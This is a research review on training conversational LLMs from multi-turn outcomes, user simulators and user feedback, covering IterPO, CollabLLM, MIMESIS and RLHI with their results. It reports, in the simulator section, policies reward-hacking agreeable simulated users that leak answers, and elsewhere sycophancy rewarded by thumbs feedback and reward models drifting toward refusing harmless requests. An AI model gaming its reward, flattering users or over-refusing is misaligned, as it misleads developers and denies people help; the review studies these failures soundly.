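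With graded scores, training can even favour the reply that does worse on average. Suppose one reply always scores 0.8, while another scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the lower average, but it gets nearly four times as much weight because e^10 is so much larger than e^8. Mukherjee and colleagues' weights, which are proportional to the score, would favour the first. A method for real users needs to average over their reactions before it compares replies, as a Q-function does.

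### Deploy, log, retrain

IterPO, or Iterative Policy Optimization, fits a new Q-function to each batch of logged conversations. Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues developed it at Meta for an assistant that suggests messages for businesses to send their customers, so that the customers buy something or leave their contact details. They describe it in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (2025). The paper's first version did not test the algorithm, and a later version replaced PPO with GRPO and added experiments.

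Each round of this batch-online training has four steps.

1. The developer deploys the current policy and logs a batch of complete conversations.
2. Every reply in the log gets a target, which is the final reward discounted by the number of turns still to come. With a discount of 0.9, if a sale on the third turn earns 0.8, the three replies get targets of 0.65, 0.72 and 0.80.
3. The developer trains a Q-function to predict these targets from the history and the reply, in the same way as an ordinary reward model.
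4. The policy writes eight new replies to each logged history, the Q-function scores them, and single-turn GRPO makes the better ones more likely. The developer then deploys the new policy.

No user takes part in the third and fourth steps. The Q-function's scores already include an estimate of how the rest of the conversation would go, so the developer can use standard software for one-step RLHF.

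Unlike ArCHer's critic, IterPO's Q-function is trained only on observed outcomes. This makes its targets noisier, because a good question gets a target of 0 whenever a later dead link makes the conversation fail.

The method relies on a theorem about Q^π, the expected outcome if the old policy π continues the conversation after a given reply. The new policy is at least as good as the old one over the whole conversation if, in every history, its replies have an average Q^π at least as high as that of the old policy's replies.

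If the new policy writes only the first reply and the old one writes the rest, the result is, by assumption, no worse than using the old policy throughout. If the new policy also writes the second reply, the result is again no worse, because the assumption holds for whatever history the first reply led to. The same argument applies to each later reply, until the new policy writes them all.

The assumption has to hold in the histories that the new policy reaches, while the Q-function learned from those the old policy reached. Jiang and colleagues also prove a version that allows for errors:

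V(new) − V(old) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) × average of [β × KL − δ − 2ε]

V is the expected total reward and γ is the discount. ε is the Q-function's largest error for any history and reply, δ measures how far GRPO falls short of the best policy for that Q-function, and β weights a penalty for moving away from the old policy. In the experiments β is 0, so the right-hand side can't be positive. The theorem then limits how much worse the new policy can get, but guarantees an improvement only if there are no errors. The limit is also loose, because with γ = 0.9, ε = 0.02 and δ = 0, the new policy could still lose 0.4 in expected total reward, which is more than the starting policy's score on three of the six tasks below.

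ε can be small only if the log contains varied replies. The Q-function's estimates are unreliable for replies missing from the log, and GRPO will push the policy towards replies whose value is overestimated. The deployed policy therefore needs some randomness in its replies. It must also succeed sometimes, because if every conversation in a batch fails, every reply has a target of 0. Jiang and colleagues suggest better prompting, or some imitation learning first, for a model that almost never reaches an agreement.

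### Six negotiations

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on six kinds of negotiation, such as agreeing on the price of a second-hand item or sharing out camping supplies. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which negotiated with a fixed copy of the same model. Each of the four rounds used 100 scenarios with four conversations per scenario, for a total of 1,600 conversations. At $2.50 each, these would cost $4,000 to hold with paid participants.

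The table shows scores averaged over 100 new scenarios and three training runs. Each score is the value of the deal, multiplied by 0.9 for every turn after the first. The single-turn baseline is IterPO with a Q-function that predicts only the immediate reward. MT-KTO labels every reply in a conversation as good if the parties reached a deal and bad if they didn't.

| Task | Before training | Single-turn baseline | MT-KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
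|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price of an item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing objects) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview (terms of a job) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (terms of a project) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

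IterPO has the highest score in five of the six tasks, with its clearest leads in Deal or No Deal and Alliance. On Ultimatum and Job Interview, its lead over the next-best method is less than two standard errors, and on Craigslist it is level with the single-turn baseline.

The Alliance result also depends on when training stops. The table uses each method's best round, chosen by its score in the training scenarios. After the fourth round, IterPO scored only 0.51 on Alliance, against 0.60 for MT-KTO. IterPO's score in the training scenarios had fallen much less, from 0.71 to 0.66, so training on the same 100 scenarios in every round may be part of the problem. Jiang and colleagues reasonably argue for keeping the best round, but a company that did so would need to test every round on new cases.

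Some of the improvement comes from speed. Closing a deal two turns earlier raises the score by 23% even if the terms are the same, and IterPO learned to propose complete deals sooner. But the average value of the deals, before any discount for time, also rose in all six tasks. After training, the policy revealed what the objects were worth to it in 57% of Deal or No Deal conversations, down from 71%, and used what the other party had said in 91%, up from 83%. Both skills help the policy's own side, and the reward measured only that side's outcome.

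Results depend heavily on how a method uses the log, as two other baselines show. One applied PPO directly to the logged replies and hardly improved on the untrained model in any task. IterPO had the same kind of log but could score new replies with its Q-function. The other baseline imitated all conversations that ended in a deal and also gained little. But it weighted good and bad deals equally, so it isn't a fair test of weighting conversations by outcome, as DRIFT does.

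Results were more mixed with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B. IterPO scored far higher than the alternatives on Job Interview and Alliance, and about the same as the best alternative on three other tasks. On CaSiNo, the untrained model almost never made a deal, scoring 0.02. Four rounds of IterPO raised that only to 0.06, while MT-KTO reached 0.23.

These experiments don't show that IterPO works with people. A language model that plays the same role in every round is a more stable conversation partner than a company's customers, so its reactions should be easier for a Q-function to predict.

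### How old can the conversations be?

For most of these methods, the age of a conversation matters less than how much the policy has changed since it was collected. If the squared importance weight averages 1.1 per turn, weighting leaves the equivalent of about a tenth of the data after 24 turns, and if it averages 1.5, less than a tenth is left after six.

| Method | Conversations it can use | What limits their age |
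|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Any log, if the old model's reply probabilities are available | Differences between the models multiply with every turn |
| Offline Q-learning | Any log with outcomes | The new policy has to stay close to the logged replies |
| ArCHer | Everything from earlier versions of the policy, plus new conversations | Values for untried replies remain guesses until users respond to them |
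| DRIFT | One batch from the starting model | Training can only strengthen behaviour already in the batch |
| IterPO | The latest batch | The Q-function assumes that the policy which held the conversations will continue them |

DRIFT could also train on logs from an older, weaker model, but p_ref would then be that model, and training would pull the new model towards the older one's behaviour. IterPO could use earlier batches too, but the developer would need a different way to fit the Q-function, because the outcomes in those batches came from a policy no longer in use. The ArCHer baseline in Jiang and colleagues' test kept every batch, but each round trained on a sample no larger than one batch, so the test gives little evidence of how useful the older conversations were.

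Calendar time does matter in one respect, because all these methods assume that users still respond as they did in the log. In importance weighting, for example, the factors for the user's replies cancel only if they are the same for both models. Suppose the broadband company has since replaced its routers with ones that reset themselves. Customers who write "How do I reset it?" now nearly always mean the password, so training on last year's successful router instructions would teach the new model to give the wrong answer, even if the policy hadn't changed.

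## Can simulated users replace real ones?

Most of the training experiments so far, including Gao and colleagues' tests of REFUEL, used a language model to simulate the user. The simulator supplies the user responses that old logs lack, without the need to pay people.

Whether a simulator can replace people depends on what the developer needs it to do. A simulator may write like a person but not react to mistakes like one. Even if it does both, training a policy with it may not improve how the policy performs with people, which is the developer's ultimate goal. Few studies have checked this, because each simulator requires training a new policy and testing it with a group of participants.

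### How to build a simulator

Most developers simulate users by prompting a general-purpose model. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to train assistants that help users work out what they want. They gave the model the task, the user's goal and the conversation so far, and told it to stay in character, make occasional mistakes and start with vague or incomplete requests. The model then wrote either the user's next message or a signal to end the conversation.

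The alternative is to train the simulator on messages that people wrote. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The method is ordinary next-word training with the roles swapped, so the loss covers the user's messages u and treats the assistant's replies a as context:

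−[log P(u₁ | z) + log P(u₂ | z, u₁, a₁) + log P(u₃ | z, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂) + …]

Here z is a short summary of what the user wanted, which another model writes after reading the whole conversation. In one training example, a user asks for a website as a PDF, gets a list of steps, asks whether the assistant can do it instead, learns that it can't, and leaves. The simulator learns to produce both of the user's messages and then a special marker for leaving, which doesn't show whether the user was satisfied.

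### The case for simulators

The most obvious advantage of simulated users is scale. When Wang and colleagues used a simulator to train a policy on maths, each of ten updates used 8,192 conversations, and the run took roughly four to eight hours on 32 GPUs. Collecting those 81,920 conversations from paid participants would cost about $205,000, at the $2.50 per conversation assumed earlier, and take about 13,700 hours of their time.

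Simulated users can also go back to an earlier turn, and an untested policy can't harm them. Wu and colleagues rely on resets to score single replies. After each candidate reply, the assistant and the simulated user continue for a few turns, and the reply's score is the average over such continuations of

task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task score comes from comparing the final document, program or answer with a reference. The second term is a penalty of λ for each token the user has to read or write. A judge model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

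In simulated tests, Llama-3.1-8B trained this way beat the same model with a prompt to ask questions by 1.8 BLEU points in document editing, 2.0 percentage points in coding and 4.0 in maths. (The paper's headline gain of 18.5% averages the relative increases, which look large because the starting scores in coding and maths were only 11.0% and 12.5%.)

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to write documents with an assistant. CollabLLM increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, compared with assistants trained without it.

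This is the best evidence that training with a prompted simulator can help real people, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator was realistic. The reward favoured engagement, and the prompt told simulated users to let the assistant ask for clarification, so training would encourage questions even if the simulated users were otherwise unlike people. People writing documents seem to have liked the result, but customers trying to fix a broken router might not.

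### How simulator errors add up

Wang and colleagues prove a bound for simulator error that matches their bound for training on old logs. Let δ_t measure how much the real and simulated users' responses differ after turn t. It is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across all possible user messages, averaged over the policy's conversations with real users. For a conversation of H turns,

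|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max × [H·δ₀ + (H−1)·δ₁ + … + 1·δ_(H−1)]

J is again the expected total reward, and R_max is an upper limit on the size of the reward at any turn. An unrealistic message changes the history for every later turn, so early errors count more in the bound. If only the end of the conversation earns a reward, the bound is again smaller, at most R_max times the unweighted sum of the δs.

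In the broadband example, 10% of real customers leave when the assistant asks its question. Suppose that no simulated customers do. The simulator's probability of leaving is then 0.1 too low, and its probabilities of the other responses are 0.1 too high in total, so δ is 0.2. The simulator overestimates the success rate of asking by 9.5 points, well within the bound of 20 points.

The bound applies to one fixed policy, but training changes the policy. If the old broadband assistant always answered at once and the simulator reproduces those conversations perfectly, δ is 0 and no test on the company's logs will find a fault. The simulated customers' endless patience matters only once the policy tries asking the question during training. Training favours replies that get too favourable a response from the simulator, so simulator errors that had no effect at the start can come to determine what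 the policy learns.

Training the simulator on human messages doesn't remove this problem. Suh and colleagues warn that their simulator, which learned from conversations with older assistants, may respond unrealistically as the new assistant changes.

### Customers who are too easy to help

According to Wang and colleagues, prompted simulators tend to accept wrong answers and leak the solution, which is in their prompt so they can check the assistant's work. A policy can then earn rewards by exploiting the simulator instead of doing the task, an example of reward hacking.

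The paper doesn't measure how often either fault occurred. In its experiments, only leaking could have raised the reward directly, because the reward depends on whether the assistant's final answer is correct. A simulated student who mentions the right answer lets the assistant copy it and score 1, while one who accepts a wrong answer ends the conversation with a score of 0. Agreeable users are more dangerous when they also supply the reward, or when a judge model treats their thanks as evidence of success.

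The document-editing results are consistent with the policy exploiting the simulator. The policy trained with the prompted simulator scored lower than the untrained model in the test, and its output grew from about 2,500 tokens per conversation to 4,000. But a policy that had merely adapted to an unusual kind of user could show the same pattern.

Simulated users also leak information by giving it too early. A simulated broadband customer whose prompt mentions a forgotten password may open with "How do I reset my account password?" Training on such customers gives a policy no incentive to learn to ask which reset they mean. This error leads the policy to ask too few questions, while simulated customers with endless patience lead it to ask too many, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

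Wang and colleagues try to fix this by training the simulator on what they describe as real human conversations. But according to their appendix, Qwen3-235B wrote the user's messages in those conversations and also played the user in the test. The better results with this simulator therefore show that training with a close imitation of the test user helps, but they provide no evidence about people.

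### Writing like a person and reacting like one

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents for airlines and shops. Participants received written instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, then dealt with the same agent as the simulated customers. Three separate groups of people each covered all 165 tasks, which made it possible to measure how much people differ from each other.

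The researchers counted habits such as politeness, repetition and accusing the agent of mistakes. If a simulator shows a habit at rate M and people show it at rate H, its score for that habit is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

A simulator that complains half as often as people therefore scores 67. The table gives the results for four simulators and, for comparison, the agreement between groups of people. The overall score also covers task outcomes and how users rated the agent.

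| User | Writing style | Sharing information | Asking for clarification | Reacting to errors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 | 56.3 | 71.1 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall score of the 31 simulators. In general, the simulators were too polite, too similar to one another, and gave complete information at the start. When the agent made an error, they tended to quietly try something else, whereas people would object.

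Writing like a person and reacting like one are fairly separate abilities. Of these four models, Qwen3-235B came closest to people in writing style but was furthest from them in its reactions to errors. Wang and colleagues used this model's messages in place of human ones in their experiments. Their prompt and tasks were different, but there is still reason to doubt that it responds to mistakes as people do.

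The scores compare only overall frequencies, so a simulator that complained at the right rate but at the wrong moments would get a perfect score. The participants were paid to play customers, and someone whose own flight has been cancelled might be less patient than they were.

Simulated users are also poor judges of how a conversation felt. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%.

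Simulated users came closer to real ones on task outcomes. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o or GPT-5 as the user differed from its rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average. The difference between groups of people was 8 points.

The gap can be much larger with newer models. *MIMESIS* reports that an agent using GPT-5.5 completed 63.6% of τ-bench tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. A developer relying on those simulators would expect less than half the failure rate that occurred with real users.

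More difficult simulated users aren't necessarily more realistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM, the model in the last row of the table, to imitate human users. When it replaced a prompted simulator, GPT-4o's score in maths and coding conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They conclude that realistic users expose weaknesses that cooperative ones hide. That may be true, but a bad simulator can also lower the score. In the *MIMESIS* comparison, Qwen3.5 models that hadn't been trained to act as users lowered the agent's success rate to about 48%, which was 15 or 16 points too low. Only a comparison with people can show whether a lower score is more accurate.

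Naous and colleagues also found that better assistants made worse simulators. Zhou and colleagues' results were more mixed, with a model's general ability not reliably predicting how well it simulated users outside OpenAI's GPT series. UserLM probably scored low on τ-bench because it was trained on open-ended chats, whereas τ-bench customers have detailed instructions. A simulator trained on human messages may therefore need messages from the kind of conversation it will simulate.

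### Does a better simulator produce a better assistant?

Suh and colleagues tested this by training the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with several user simulators built from one 14-billion-parameter model. They did not change the training algorithm or the judge models that scored the conversations.

They then compared each trained assistant with the original. In one test, the assistants wrote the last reply in each of the 1,024 real conversations in WildBench, which was held out from training, and judge models checked the replies against a list of requirements. In a second test, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, and chose between replies from two assistants at each of at least five turns. The table shows how often the trained assistant won, with 50% meaning no improvement.

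| Simulator used in training | WildBench (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| Prompted, real opening messages | 59.9 | – |
| Prompted, real opening messages and varied personas | 61.3 | – |
| Trained on human messages | 68.4 | 58.1 |

With people, the 95% interval was 46.5 to 54.9 for the assistant trained with the prompted simulator and 54.3 to 61.8 for the assistant trained with the simulator that learned from human messages. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the second assistant 57.3% of the time. So the choice of simulator affected what real people thought of the assistant.

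The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training the simulator on human messages, because the trained simulator also began each conversation with a real person's opening message, while the basic prompted one invented its own. On WildBench, real openings alone raised the win rate by 4.5 points, about a third of the gap between the two. Any developer with logs can easily make this improvement. Participants in the human study might well have noticed it, but the study didn't include the improved prompted simulators.

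Participants also judged one reply at a time, and the conversation continued from whichever reply they chose. The study therefore shows which assistant wrote better replies within a shared conversation, but not which would have produced the better document by itself, even though the training was meant to improve whole conversations.

The prompted simulator's failure is surprising because Suh and colleagues took their prompt from CollabLLM, which succeeded with real people. But Wu and colleagues used a larger assistant, a different model to play the user, and a reward for engagement and brevity, any of which might explain the difference. The two studies also used different measures, satisfaction in one and preferences between replies in the other. A prompted simulator can evidently be good enough in some set-ups, but nobody has shown which part of the set-up matters.

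The benefit of a better simulator also depended on the task. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the human-message simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic prompted simulator, by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. The two assistants did not differ significantly in maths or coding, where the right answer depends less on what the user says during the conversation.

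### Testing on an unfamiliar simulator

Suh and colleagues also ran a cheaper check, testing the assistant with a simulator that it didn't train with. They used the same judge models as in training. Scores are out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with the prompted simulator | Trained with the human-message simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
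| Trained on human messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Trained on human messages from a later set | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Tests with the prompted simulator can't distinguish the two trained assistants, but tests with either of the other simulators rank them as people did. The later set of conversations shared none with the first and came mostly from users of newer models, so the better assistant had learned more than one simulator's habits.

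The sizes of the gains are misleading, however. The assistant trained with the prompted simulator gained 12 points against an unfamiliar and more realistic user, yet real people couldn't tell it from the original. Some of those 12 points may come from the assistant learning what the judge models reward. A test with an unfamiliar simulator is useful for comparing two assistants, but a higher score doesn't mean people will notice an improvement.

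This matters for *MIMESIS*, whose results for trained agents come from simulated users. Its simulator is the most elaborate one described here. The researchers, most of them at Meta, first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict people's next messages. The simulator then learned to write a thought, hidden from the agent, before each message. It learned this from 2,155 conversations in which people had reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies.

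Reinforcement learning then taught the simulator 13 kinds of difficult behaviour found in those conversations. The most common was judging an answer by a standard that the user hadn't mentioned. Others include adding requirements late and refusing to answer a clarifying question. In simulated customer-service conversations, a judge model scored whether the assigned behaviour appeared (e), came at a suitable point (p), seemed natural (n) and fitted the facts of the case (c):

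reward = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

The simulator received only half the reward if it described the behaviour instead of showing it.

The larger version of the simulator scored 94.0 on RealUserSim, a test of how closely simulated conversations follow human ones, while Claude Opus 5 scored 80.6. It also led on SOUL, a broader set of simulation tasks, by 65.7 to 64.9. The SOUL result is less impressive because the simulator's reinforcement learning used SOUL tasks.

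The researchers then trained agents with either GPT-5.5 or *MIMESIS* as the simulated user, and tested them with nine other simulators in eight environments. Agents trained with *MIMESIS* scored 29.5 on average, compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with each of the nine simulators.

They raised the average to 31.1 by using the simulator's private thoughts. After each conversation, a coaching model read the simulated user's thought and next message and wrote a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training then put more weight on the words in the reply that the agent would have been more likely to write after reading the note. Real users rarely give such detailed feedback, so simulation has an advantage here apart from cost. But a language model writes the thoughts, and they are useful only if they resemble what people would think.

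The gains were consistent across nine simulators, so the agents are unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one. But Suh and colleagues' results give reason to test the agents with people before assuming that a gain of 3 to 5 points carries over to real users.

### How much human data does a simulator need?

Suh and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations from WildChat. Removing duplicates, non-English conversations and messages that many users had copied and pasted left 301,396, and they used 268,636 of these to train the simulator. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model on them took 120 GPU-hours.

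At $2.50 each, those conversations would have cost about $670,000 to collect. Training directly on paid conversations would cost $256,000 in the earlier example, so it would make no sense to buy this much data to build a simulator for a single training run. A simulator saves money if the conversations already exist, or if the developer uses it for many runs.

Fewer human conversations might be enough, but Suh and colleagues' scaling experiment didn't test this, because it varied the size of the simulator and not the amount of human data. With a trained simulator of 32 billion parameters, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose from 68.4% to 75.0%, whereas a larger prompted simulator brought no significant gain. So a developer who already has plenty of human conversations can train a better assistant from them by using a larger simulator.

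The other projects don't settle the question either. *MIMESIS* used far more data, training on 21.2 million examples from 62 collections before moving to the 2,155 annotated conversations. Wang and colleagues used just 1,860 conversations for their maths simulator, but the simulator had to imitate another language model, which is probably more predictable than people.

The number of conversations matters less if they don't show how users respond to what the new policy will do. Suppose a company trains a simulator only on the earlier log of 1,000 broadband conversations, in which the assistant asked its question ten times. If customers leave 10% of the time when asked, there is a 35% chance that none of those ten left. The training data would then contain no evidence that the question can drive customers away. Adding WildChat would provide many examples of people responding to questions, but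 those people wouldn't be customers waiting for their internet connection to come back.

Suh and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the simulator's errors. The developer could start from a real conversation and simulate only a few more turns, which leaves less time for errors to build up. But a short continuation may end before the benefit of a good question appears. The developer could also collect human conversations with the updated assistant from time to time and retrain the simulator on them, much as DAgger collects new expert labels for each new set of situations.

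The second approach may need little data if the developer knows what to look for. In the broadband case, 500 conversations that include the question would be enough to estimate the share of customers who leave, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. The developer could then make simulated customers leave at that rate in as many conversations as training requires. The 500 conversations would have to come from the company's own customers, since paid participants have a reason to stay to the end.

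## What do users' own reactions say about a conversation?

To learn from its own customers, a company has to judge from their reactions how each conversation went. Explicit feedback is what users give deliberately to rate the assistant, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is anything else they write or do that may show how well the conversation went, such as correcting the assistant, buying something or coming back the next day.

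### Surveys and the people who answer them

*Contextual Bandit Applications in a Customer Support Bot* (Sajeev, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that learned from explicit feedback. Like the broadband assistant, Microsoft's support bot had to choose whether to offer a solution at once, ask which of several problems the customer meant, or say that it hadn't understood. After its final answer, it asked whether it had solved the problem. The reward was 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The policy trained only on sessions where the customer gave one of these answers, about 15 to 20% of the total, judging by the sample sizes in the experiments.

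In a test with live customers, the share of "yes" survey answers was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the previous policy. However, customers who give up partway through may never see a survey. In the broadband case where 90 in 100 customers mean the router, answering at once helps 90% of customers, while asking first helps only 85.5% because some leave when asked. But if everyone who receives a final answer fills in the survey, asking first gets 95% "yes" and answering at once gets 90%. The company would choose to ask first even though that helps fewer customers, and more surveys wouldn't correct the mistake.

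Customers who see the survey also differ in how likely they are to answer it. If 60% of customers get help, and 10% of them answer compared with 30% of those who don't get help, only 33% of the answers will be "yes". The company can still rank two policies correctly if this bias is the same for both. But a policy whose apologies make unhappy customers less likely to answer can raise its score without helping more customers.

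Microsoft's other measures didn't always match the survey results. The trained policy got a higher share of "yes" answers than the bot's original hand-written rules, but it also sent more customers to human agents. Sajeev and colleagues think it sent more because it more often decided that no solution matched. If those sessions ended without a survey, the score left out the hardest cases.

The researchers then added these escalations to the reward. Escalations fell by 2.3% and the share of "yes" answers rose by 4.7%, but "assumed success" fell by 1.7%. That measure counts a session as a success if the bot gave an answer and the customer neither complained nor asked for a human, so it can include customers who gave up as well as those who fixed the problem.

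Thumbs and emoji reactions, such as the "Love" reactions that Meta has used in training, have the same selection problem because users can ignore them. They usually rate a single reply, and they show whether the user liked it, not whether it was right. Users may like flattery, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o.

### Corrections in the next message

Users often respond to a poor reply by correcting it or rephrasing their request, so researchers have tried to extract feedback from the next message. Four studies have counted such feedback in WildChat, and their estimates depend heavily on what they looked for. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang et al., 2024) used a list of signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, such as thanks or a request for a revision. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi et al., 2026) counted explicit feedback on the previous reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu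 et al., 2025) also counted refinements and clarifications of a request. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled messages by hand and included requests for anything missing from the reply.

| Study | Unit | Criticism or correction | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Conversations with at least two turns | 9% | 4% |
| Peng and colleagues | Messages after the first | 17% | 1% |
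| Jin and colleagues | Messages after the first | 36% | 2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Messages after the first, in 34 conversations | 92%, including praise | – |

The last figure is high partly because the 34 conversations were long, with about six user messages each. According to Jin and colleagues, WildChat conversations average 2.5 turns, and after the fifth turn 83% of user messages are new attempts at the same request, with feedback. Praise is rare in every count, probably because most satisfied users leave or move on to something else.

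The studies differ on whether some messages are good or bad signs. Peng and colleagues may treat a follow-up question about the reply as positive engagement, while Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as negative feedback. Either reading can be right, because a student may ask for more detail when an explanation was interesting or when it was incomplete.

Praise and complaints can also be misleading even when their meaning is clear. Liu and colleagues found that some users praise a model for going along with a harmful request, to encourage it to continue. Peng and colleagues found that users also complain when a model correctly refuses. They trained a reward model on 186,000 replies labelled by users' reactions, after correcting 572 misleading labels of this kind. In tests with sensitive requests, the smaller version of the reward model scored the correct refusal higher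 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% without the corrections.

But the corrections also made the reward model favour refusing harmless requests more often. It ranked the helpful answer higher 72.0% of the time, down from 97.0%. Changing 0.3% of the labels had large effects, both good and bad, so a developer can't assume that rare errors will average out.

Other corrections suit the user who makes them but would be wrong for someone else. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to classify whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of the feedback that way.

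Selection makes this worse, because users correct the assistant only when it misunderstands them. In the original broadband example, 60 in 100 customers want router instructions and 40 want to reset their password. If the assistant always gives router instructions, only the customers who wanted a password reset will correct it. A developer who used these corrections to rewrite the assistant's first reply would teach it to give password instructions straight away, and its success rate would fall from 60% to 40%.

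### Does the correction help a model write a better reply?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve 1,000 replies that real users had criticised, with and without seeing the criticism. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the criticism and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

Another model judged whether each problem was fixed, but its verdicts on these real conversations agreed only weakly with a human check. A second test used 2,000 replies to which a model had added errors, and there the verdicts agreed much better with people's. In that test, feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and Qwen's from 42.7% to 77.9%. So feedback probably helps, but how much it helps in ordinary conversations is uncertain.

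A judge that didn't see the feedback often missed the improvement. In real conversations where only the rewrite with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge preferred that rewrite in 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. In the rest, it called a tie or chose the reply that still had the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that this is why earlier studies found little value in user feedback.

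Their explanation accounts for only part of the earlier results. Liu and colleagues compared rewrites that used the feedback with replies the same model wrote from scratch. A reward model preferred the rewrites 19% of the time without the feedback in its input and 48% with it. Including the feedback removed most of the rewrites' disadvantage, but they still weren't preferred overall. Starting from a weak model's reply may have limited their quality. Training on such rewrites improved scores on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer ones.

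### RLHI: rewriting replies and scoring them for a particular user

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, developed two training methods that they call Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The first is User-Guided Rewrites.

1. A model finds messages in which the user tries again and gives feedback on the last reply.
2. Llama 3.1 8B rewrites that reply using the feedback. If the user asked for statistics, the new version includes them.
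3. A language model summarises the user's past conversations as a "persona", for example someone who likes concise answers with evidence.
4. A reward model scores both replies with that persona in mind. The researchers discard the pair if the rewrite scores lower than the original, or if it fails a further check of quality.
5. Training with DPO makes the rewrite more likely than the original.

For a conversation history x, persona p, rewrite y⁺ and original reply y⁻, the last step maximizes the average of

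log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p))])

π_ref is the model before training. The expression grows as the policy favours the rewrite over the original more strongly than π_ref did, and β controls how sharply it responds to that difference.

The second method, User-Based Rewards, also works for requests without any follow-up. The policy writes 64 replies to a request, and the reward model scores them for the user's persona. The highest- and lowest-scoring replies form the pair for DPO. The reward model is an existing one, so the user affects the scores only through the summary of their history.

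The main test used the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's o3 read each user's earlier conversations to judge what that user would prefer, then compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's originals. The table shows how often each model's replies beat the originals when the model saw only the current conversation.

| Training | Personalisation (%) | Following instructions (%) | Overall (%) |
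|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| User-Guided Rewrites | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Rewards without the persona | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| User-Based Rewards | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement didn't depend on the users' reactions. Rewriting replies without the feedback raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and using the feedback added another 5.7. Similarly, using the persona added 3.4 points over ordinary rewards. When the model also received the persona during the test, User-Guided Rewrites scored 54.9%, still 7.6 points ahead of the version without feedback.

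Ten people also compared replies, judging 50 turns each, and preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained one 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They weren't the users who had written the messages, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of the other training. (RLHI also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but simulated users supplied the feedback for that experiment.)

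The gain in the main test was 2.5 points without the filtering in step 4 and about 23 with it, which shows how noisy the raw feedback was. But a filter that keeps feedback only when a reward model rates the result favourably may also discard valid corrections, since models often fail to detect improvements.

The training conversations were also partly synthetic. The researchers kept the users' messages but had Llama rewrite ChatGPT's replies, to avoid training on ChatGPT's output. A user who asked for statistics was responding to ChatGPT's reply, and Llama's version may already have included some. User-Based Rewards generated new replies during training, but no user responded to them. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, but they didn't test this.

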